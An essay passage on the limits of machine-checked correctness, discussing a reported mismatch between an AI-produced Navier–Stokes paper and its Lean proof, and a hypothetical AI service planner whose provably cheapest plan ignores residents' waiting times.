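Mathematicians face a similar problem with proofs they can't easily read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI released a paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

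If Hansen is right, the result is correct and the computer has checked a proof of it, but the paper explains a different argument. That argument may also be sound, but the Lean check doesn't verify it. Someone who only wants to know whether the result holds can rely on the code. A mathematician who wants to use the ideas in her own work would probably start with the paper, and might build on a step that no one has verified.

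An answer can also be correct by a standard that the people affected don't accept. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts. Software has checked a proof that no permitted plan costs less than the system's. Residents of some districts still object because they would wait far too long for service.

The residents are arguing that the system's requirements should have been different, and the proof shows only that the plan is the cheapest one that meets them. Yang suggests that experts could turn the objection into a requirement that no district waits longer than a set time, and ask the system whether any plan meets it. If none does, the residents and planners can compare the cost of adding resources with the effects of relaxing another requirement.

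To get that far, the residents need an accurate explanation of what the system considered and what it left out. Suppose the planners blame the long waits on a shortage of vehicles, when the real cause is that nobody gave the system a limit on waiting times. The residents might campaign for more vehicles and get them. The system could then produce another plan, again provably the cheapest, that uses the new vehicles somewhere else.
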